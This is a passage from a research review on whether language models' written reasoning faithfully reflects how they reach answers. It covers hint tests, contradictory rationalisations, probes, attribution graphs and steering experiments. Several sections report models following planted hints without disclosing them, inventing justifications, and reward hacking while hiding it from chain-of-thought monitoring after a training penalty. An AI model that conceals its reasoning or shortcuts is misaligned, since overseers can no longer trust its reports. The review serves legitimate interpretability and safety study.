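Whether or not the answer changes after an edit to the written reasoning, the result needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues point out that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may only show that strange text confuses it. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. In their example, someone deletes the step 144 = 12 × 12 from an explanation of why √144 is 12, and the model still answers 12. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used it in the original run and recalled a memorised fact once the step was gone, since models often have several routes to the same result.

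### Contradictions, silent corrections and illogical shortcuts

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificial changes such as planted hints or edited drafts. They wrote 7,400 pairs such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the places swapped, so that one answer should be yes and the other no. They asked each question ten times, and counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

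The rate was 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. With a small reasoning budget, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 3.2%, partly because it declined to answer more often for lack of information. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes all 25 times to one version of the question and 23 out of 25 times to the reverse. It could not recall when one of the films came out, and the date it gave varied to support the answer.

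Each of these responses can be a valid argument from the date it states. The problem appears only when the two are compared, because their premises contradict each other. The pattern doesn't prove that the model chose its answer before reasoning, however. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts and so reach different answers. They still think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began.

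Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for silent corrections, where a model makes a mistake and later continues as if it had not. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the change, and reached the right final answer. Silent corrections made up at most 0.12% of correct responses on a set of school maths problems and about 2% on a harder set. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect the models had seen many of these questions in training. The banana case is weak evidence of hidden computation, since the correct equation appears in the text and the wrong one may have been a slip in notation.

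Illogical shortcuts, in which a model takes a clearly illogical step at a crucial point without acknowledging it, are more serious. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, and found such shortcuts in some of the solutions that ended in the right answer. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied the usual formula for the sum of a geometric series to a divergent one, which has no finite sum. When asked to assess the solution in a separate conversation, the same model recognised the flaw. Shortcuts also appeared in solutions to problems from the December 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised those answers.

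A model can reach the right answer at the end of such a solution in two ways. It may have found the answer by some other route and used the bad step to fill a gap in the write-up, which would make the account unfaithful as well as invalid. Or it may have relied on the bad step and reached the right answer by luck, in which case the solution is invalid but could still be a faithful account. Arcuschin and colleagues say they can't prove that the models were taking shortcuts rather than making honest mistakes. Their automatic grader also wrongly flagged 73 of 2,817 steps in genuine solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so they reviewed the flagged Putnam solutions by hand.

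### Omission or falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint design doesn't distinguish between leaving something out and misdescribing it. They tested this objection on three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). They reproduced the usual poor result with the standard test, where at least 80% of the hint-driven answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

They then ran other tests on the same chains. One replaced the chain with dots, and another trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. In the forgetting test, at least half of Llama-3.2-3B's eligible chains contained a step that affected the answer, though the share was much lower for gemma-3-4b. This standard is lenient, because a chain passes if a single step affects the answer, even if the other steps have no effect.

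Their next experiment asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question, and kept those in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They reasoned that this figure should rise with k if the explanations were merely incomplete, and stay flat if they were truly unfaithful. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside the suggested answer, it hardly rose at all.

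The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses, independently each time, would reach 89% at k = 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Increasing k gives the model more attempts without allowing any one explanation to be longer. The measure separates hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints that it almost never mentions, but a user normally reads only one response.

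Zaman and Srivastava's last experiment bears more directly on whether the text matters. They took reasoning that a model had written with the hint in the prompt but without mentioning it, and attached it to the original prompt, which had no hint. They then measured

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the original prompt and the new reasoning) − P(hinted answer, given the original prompt and the original reasoning).

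For the professor hint, this difference was reliably above zero for every model and task, so the hint worked partly by changing the reasoning, which changed the answer (the indirect effect). The direct effect, measured by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning, was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata, which gives the answer away, and usually smaller for the black squares.

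These results are evidence that such reasoning sometimes affects the answer. But a one-sided argument for option C will make a model more likely to choose C even if the argument was written to fit a hint. An indirect effect shows that the text influenced the answer, though the text may still misstate why the model began to favour C.

Barez and colleagues briefly accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. A distinction elsewhere in their paper answers the objection better. They call an account "lossy, not false" if it leaves out a shortcut that ran alongside the model's stated reasoning, and actively misleading if a bias decided the answer but the text presents other reasons as decisive. Leaving out a hint that changed the answer is therefore harmful, even though some omissions are harmless.

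### When the answer needs the writing

In most hint experiments, the model can use the hint without writing any reasoning, because a sentence saying that the answer is A needs no working out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes it easy for the model to leave the hint out of its written reasoning, and that the reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to use the hint.

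METR tested this with mathematics questions whose answers were whole numbers, to make guessing impractical. It kept only questions that a model got wrong in all ten tries, then supplied a clue to the right answer. If the model now succeeded, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One was a note in a software project that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and work out 4,056. METR also asked each model to solve the clues without written reasoning. It classed a clue as requiring reasoning if, without it, the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

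METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of that kind and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model received the question and the reasoning, but not the clue, and had to detect whether the first model had used one. It was right on 99.3% of the runs with clues and 96.2% of the runs without them.

The near-perfect result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, under which a chain passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7, passes because it shows the arithmetic it did, even though its story about where the numbers came from is false. When METR counted a chain as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.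 METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues consistently, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise tended to ignore them.

Scott Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini models mostly hid their use of hints when the hints were simple. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. Every model followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance agreement would explain, by margins ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hints required computation, the rate fell to near the level expected from chance.

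This is compatible with the finding of Chen and colleagues that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because what matters is how hard the model's actual route to the answer is. When a hard question comes with an easy hint, the hint helps the model reach the answer, and the model can use it without needing to write about it.

If a model can't reach an answer without writing, then something it wrote must have helped produce the answer. This is the best general reason to trust long reasoning on hard problems, but it doesn't show that every sentence helped, or that the helpful part means what it appears to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to use meaningless filler solved more problems when they could write it, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Also, the necessary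 writing may be in the long draft, while the short proof at the end is written afresh. In that case, the argument supports treating the draft as a record of the work, but not the proof.

### Reasoning written from a known answer

Developers sometimes give a model both a question and its answer and ask for reasoning that connects them, so they know that the answer came before the reasoning. They do this because good answers are plentiful but step-by-step reasoning is scarce, and other models then learn from the reasoning produced. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how far the visible answer shapes such reasoning. They used questions that people had asked chatbots, so the answers were mostly ordinary prose rather than proofs.

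They measured three kinds of dependence. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning. Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once the model has the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring concerns the writing process. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning so far, then at each token Peng and colleagues compute

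H(next token, given Q and R) − H(next token, given Q, R and A)

and average the result over the whole text. A value of zero means that, on average, seeing the answer made the model no more certain of what to write next. A high value means that the answer was guiding the text throughout, even if none of its words appeared.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring, so the reasoning depended more on the answer even though it looked more independent. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. All three measures fell when the model first wrote an outline with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then filled it in. Models trained on text from a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on text written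 under the instruction to withhold the answer.

The style of such reasoning is poor evidence of how it was produced. Instructions can ask for a text that reads as if the writer discovered the conclusion along the way. Some models have also learned to reason from examples whose writers already had the answer.

### Penalties on the reasoning itself

Training can also change what a model writes about its methods. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, which is a form of reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the grading rather than by doing the task. In most of the test settings, they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time, and they often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead. The training did not penalise them for disclosing the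 hints.

In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's chain of thought. In Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the company gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

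A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training reinforces whichever works. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it doesn't mean that the model stopped disclosing 61% of its hacks. It still mentioned nearly two thirds of them at the end. But anyone judging the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was becoming more common.

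### Wrong hints, right hints and valid derivations

Most of these experiments use wrong answers because if a model switches to a wrong option that it did not choose before, the hint is the likely cause. Every hint in Young's study pointed to a wrong option. In mathematics, though, a wrong answer also affects the argument, because no valid derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A model that defends a planted wrong answer therefore has to make a false assumption or an invalid step.

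Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 33 are multiples of 3, 20 are multiples of 5, and 6 are multiples of both, so 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 are divisible by 3 or 5. If a prompt asks for this count and suggests 53, a model can reach that answer by adding 33 and 20 and ignoring the overlap, but a proof checker would reject that step. If the prompt suggests 47, the model can write the correct calculation, and the checker would find no error. The model can write the same calculation whether it counted the multiples and arrived at 47 or started from 47 and looked for a calculation to match.

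A checker would therefore remove the cases that most hint experiments count and leave those they rarely study, so it is risky to apply their rates to checked proofs. The share of passing solutions that rest on an undisclosed hint could be lower than in these experiments, because the arguments for wrong hints are gone. It could also be higher, because models may have less reason to mention a hint that agrees with their argument. One result points towards a higher share. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The difference is very large, though it comes from one model on one kind of puzzle.

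Correct hints are harder to study because a model that can already solve a problem gives the same answer with or without one. METR therefore chose questions that the models could not solve on their own, so a correct answer showed that a model had used the hint. But the models were also unlikely to produce valid derivations for questions this hard. The most important case for proofs is in between, where a model can't find the answer alone but can find a valid argument once it has the answer.

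Researchers can investigate whether a model relied on a hint by running the same problem with a right hint and a wrong one, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed the suggested answer in a cosine problem. If the model alters its reasoning to reach the wrong answer, the valid derivation it wrote with the right hint becomes suspect. This doesn't show that the derivation is unfaithful, since the model might work the problem out properly when its result agrees with the hint and alter its reasoning only when the two conflict.

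Researchers can also test a model without a hint by cutting its reasoning short. If the model answers 47 before writing any reasoning, it did not need the calculation that follows to reach that answer, even if the calculation is valid. This test works only for questions that ask for an answer, not for requests to prove a stated theorem.

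## Evidence from inside the model

Cutting a model's reasoning short shows what it would answer at that point, but not what its activations contained or which of them led to the answer. Researchers with access to the activations can investigate both directly, using probes to read information out, steering and patching to change it, and attribution graphs to trace how one part of the computation feeds into the next.

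### Probes, steering and attribution graphs

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. To make one, researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at a chosen point, and train the classifier on them. If the probe also predicts well on new questions, the activations at that point contain the information it predicts.

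A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's activations for the names of the months form a circle, which a probe can recover, but the model doesn't seem to use this circle to count six months forward. It combines the month and the number in layer 18, at the last token of the question, and probes could not reliably find a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

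To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and patching copies in activations from another run. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the activity that represents Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and switched on the activity that represents California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Disrupting the model could have produced any wrong answer, so the fact that it gave California's capital is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

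An attribution graph maps many such steps at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a more readable replacement for part of the network. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

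contribution of s to t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

They then remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. The remaining ones form a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the same features in that model.

The researchers add correction terms they can't interpret where the replacement model doesn't match the original. The graph also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to take information from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows little more than that a feature had marked B as the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

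Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, reports that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. But Anthropic estimated in 2025 that reading the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, so analysing a proof of several pages was far from feasible.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the reasoning

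Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers, which a model settles on before it starts to reason. They tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of a few objects.

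Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations x at the final colon, before the model had written anything. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged these activations separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and those it answered no. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, they measured how closely the activations point in this direction:

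score = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random question the model will answer yes has a higher score than a random question it will answer no. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sport | Logic | Accuracy on logic, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
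| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 | 62.4% → 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 64.2% → 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 | 72.4% → 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 | 78.4% → 88.6% |

Outside logic, the AUC is above 0.9 in all but one case. Cox and colleagues suggest that it is lower for logic because the models work out those answers while writing. Written reasoning did improve accuracy most on logic, which fits this explanation, but the differences between models don't fit it. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from writing and also has the highest AUC on logic, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and has the lowest. A low AUC may therefore sometimes mean that a weak model's answers are erratic, rather than that its reasoning produced them.

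Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction w affects the answer by replacing x with x + αw at every token after the prompt. A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers in every case. Random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, as we would expect if a strong enough push reduces a model to guessing between two options. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes had less effect.

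A model doesn't always keep its early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that supported the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models needed reasoning least on these questions, so they could answer without the text and still follow it when it was wrong.

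The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its AUC was well below those of the smaller models on every task except anachronisms, and steering along w had hardly more effect than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models mostly determine their answers while writing. Results from one model can't establish this, but they are a reason not to apply the table's figures to models trained to reason.

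### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

Cox and colleagues describe two patterns in what a model writes when steering pushes it towards a wrong answer. In confabulation, the conclusion follows from the stated premises, but the model has invented at least one of them. Asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model steered towards yes wrote that Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it then gave. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

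Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the steered answers into these categories. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as what Cox and colleagues call hallucination, which combines a false premise with a conclusion that doesn't follow. It wrongly labeled the other five as sound. When it sorted the same answers again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

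The boundaries between types of error aren't always clear, either. In a puzzle about golfers, a steered model wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel". GPT-5-mini counted this as a false premise, but a logician would call it an invalid step.

Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows that the answer bypassed the written reasoning, since the reasoning still supports the original answer. However, they steered the model at every token, including the answer tokens, so they may have just pushed it to write "no". They acknowledge this possibility and don't claim to have edited an answer that existed before the reasoning. Confabulation is harder to explain this way because the false premise comes before the conclusion and fits it.

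In mathematics, a proof checker would catch both patterns, because it rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow and an invented premise, unless someone has added that premise to the theorem's assumptions. But Cox and colleagues sorted only the answers that steering had made wrong. If a model settles early on a correct answer, it can still write a sound argument for it, and checking that argument would reveal nothing unusual.

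### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Much larger reasoning models can also reach an answer long before they write it down. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult graduate-level science questions. They tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in its reasoning, in three ways:

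- Probe: predict the answer from the activations so far. Probes that looked at a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that learns which tokens to give most weight.
- Forced answering: stop the reasoning and make the model choose an option at once.
- Monitor: ask another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the text so far has settled on, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working on a question it has already settled. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the first step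 and didn't change.

To measure this, they plotted the accuracy of each method against the position in the reasoning, fitted a smooth curve, and averaged the difference in slope:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They also calculated it with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
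|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the two sets of questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. A value near zero means that the two curves rise at similar rates, even if there is a gap between them. A probe that stayed 20 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor, but they began near chance, so most of the progress happened during the reasoning.

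Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its output, using only MMLU-Redux because GPQA-Diamond was too hard for the small ones. At the start of the reasoning, the probe was most accurate for the largest model and near chance for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A large model may be able to answer from memory a question that a small one has to work through in writing.

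Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the same dependence on difficulty without using activations. They corrupted a step in the written reasoning, removed everything after it and made the model continue. The harder a task was for a particular model, the more closely that model followed the corrupted text. They treat whether the text describes the internal computation as a separate question, which their test doesn't address.

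Boppana and colleagues also examined the moments when a model reconsiders, backtracks or announces a sudden realisation. If these were only for show, they should be just as common when the model is confident throughout. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Such moments made up about 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. The researchers write in the abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but the rate in the confident responses was a little under half the rate in the others, which is too high to support that claim.

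The timing was less clear. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, written reconsiderations were twice as likely soon after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS-120B the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The pattern also changed considerably with the number of steps that counted as "soon after". A written reconsideration is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the answer changed inside the model.

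The text that follows an early answer can still be useful. In a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the output that Python 2 would give, and its confidence rose as DeepSeek-R1 considered each option. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. If the researchers had stopped reading at step 37, they would have mistaken this for performative reasoning. Later reasoning can also be useful when the early answer is probably right, just as a mathematician who is nearly sure of an answer may still check it.

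### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Probes can show that an answer is present early, but not how the model calculated it. For that, the most detailed example is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Ameisen and colleagues traced with an attribution graph. Two main calculations run in parallel:

- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.
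- Approximate size: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. The results of the paths combine to give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105.

The features for pairs of digits are necessary because of how a feature works. It adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write f(a, b) for the total when the digits are a and b. Each digit contributes separately, so

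f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature that detected a sum of 5 directly would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. This equation implies that it would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which resembles a memorised addition table.

Changing the features in the original model largely confirmed the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed, but the estimate of the answer's size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

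When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model about its method, it described carrying the 1. Written out in full, the schoolbook calculation is

36 + 59 = (30 + 6) + (50 + 9)
= (30 + 50) + (6 + 9)
= 80 + 15
= (80 + 10) + 5
= 90 + 5
= 95.

Every line is correct, and together they prove that 36 + 59 = 95. The second and fourth lines only regroup the numbers, which the rules of addition allow, and the others use simple sums. The carried 1 is the 10 in the fourth line. However, the graph contains no step in which the model carries a 1.

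### Could the carrying explanation still be faithful?

The model gave its explanation after answering, in reply to a separate question. Lindsey and colleagues checked whether it had used a different method in that conversation than for the bare sum. They traced the answer 95 in the conversation itself and found the same features as before, so the explanation was wrong about the answer it was meant to explain.

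The model gave its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If the model had written the carrying steps first, it might have used them to get the answer. The example is therefore poor evidence about reasoning written before an answer, and bears more directly on a model that gives an answer and then writes a proof on request.

A faithful account may simplify, but the claim that the model carried the one matches the graph only in part. The model does look up what 6 and 9 make. Carrying also means that the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits, though, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the estimate of the size was still there when the last-digit path failed. A simplified account that fits would be that the model worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, and the rest from the approximate size of the numbers.

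The answer of 98 fits both accounts, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A better test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 2 and 1, whose sum has no carry, and leave the size estimate unchanged. The model should then answer 83 if it carried, or 93 if it combined a last digit of 3 with an estimate of 92.

Other networks add differently. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer network trained only to add whole numbers. The network processes the digits in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions. A digit-by-digit explanation would describe that network more accurately than it would describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the written derivation would be equally valid for both.

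### Adding months

In more recent work on arithmetic, a textbook explanation fits one case better. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. They tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied them from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Activations from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different numbers when patched. The activations therefore still contained the full sum at that point, not just the month.

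Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model adds 8 and 6 using positions on several circles, rather than as a person would on paper. Each circle records a number's remainder after division by a different number. For 14, the remainders are 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circle for 5, and 4 on the circle for 10. Larger circles locate the number more roughly. The model adds on all the circles at once, using 28 neurons in layer 18, or about 0.2% of the neurons there. Ameisen and colleagues regard an earlier description of this kind as broadly compatible with the precise and approximate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

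One way to explain the answer is to count forward through September, October, November, December, January and February. Another is to calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and subtract 12 to get the second month. Both explanations are valid, but only the second includes the model's intermediate result, 14. However, the subtraction may not describe how the model gets from 14 to February, because Feucht and colleagues found that the model can't do explicit arithmetic with remainders after division by 12.

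Many of the model's mistakes come from this conversion. When the model gave the wrong month, patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model is always right when the sum is 12 or less, but is right only 36.3% of the time across sums up to 96. Further training on the task sharpened the base-10 circles that were already there.

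The evidence that the model uses the circles is good but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could change the answers by moving numbers round the circles, but they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later computation.

### Working towards a known result

Attribution graphs can also show whether a model calculated an answer or tried to match a suggested one. The graph for the square root of 0.64 shows a calculation, while the graph for the cosine problem shows features for the suggested answer, 4, and for dividing it by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8, which confirms that it was working backwards from the suggestion.

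The graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because this depends on attention. It also can't prove that the model didn't do a calculation. When the user gave no suggestion, Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model had calculated the cosine, but they allow that it may have done something their method missed. For instance, it might have favoured values near 1 or −1, which are more common for cosines.

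Models also write towards a chosen ending in ordinary text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began that line. When researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added the idea of "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The researchers found such plans in about half the poems they examined. A proof similarly has to end at its theorem, so it would be unsurprising to find the conclusion in the activations early on.

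### When the experiment changes the process

Experiments that change a model can also change the process they are meant to test. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B and sums of three-digit numbers. The model adds one part at a time, for example 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed single numbers in 256 such chains. If the second step is changed to 611 + 30, a model that relies on the text should write 641, and one that ignores the change should write 541. Averaged across steps, the model's next number followed the change 39.3% of the time.

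They then let the model continue freely after a change, and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 13.3% it gave the right answer although its reasoning led elsewhere. In the remaining 10% it added a step that cancelled the error. For 252 + 175, for example, it made use of a planted 500 by writing

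252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325,

and reached 427. The equation is true, and a checker would accept it. But nobody would choose this route to the answer, and the model seems to have subtracted 325 only to make the planted number fit.

Kang and colleagues found evidence that the model normally uses its written steps but stops relying on a number that looks wrong. A simpler explanation of these results is that the model often doesn't need the steps. To test their explanation, the researchers recorded the attention patterns from ordinary runs and imposed them on runs with a changed number, so that the model took information from the text as it normally would. For the step they examined most closely, the model then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust and 14.7% when they imposed attention patterns from other altered runs.

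This experimentally supports the warning from Barez and colleagues that a model may switch to another route when someone removes or alters a step. The 73.3% figure doesn't measure normal behaviour, though, because imposing an attention pattern is also an intervention.

In these experiments, Kang and colleagues tested only simple addition, which the model may not need to write anything to solve. They suspect that the problem also affects harder tasks, because each step is still much easier than the whole task. If they are right, long proofs would be difficult to study by altering one line at a time, since a capable model could often repair the line or work around it.

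## Experiments on reasoning that a program has checked

The models in most of these experiments reasoned in ordinary text, which can skip steps or leave them vague. Other researchers have asked for reasoning that a program can check line by line, and some hope that a successful check will also show how the model reached its answer.

### Typed chain of thought

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind. It treats the successful conversion of a model's reasoning into a well-typed proof as "a strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness".

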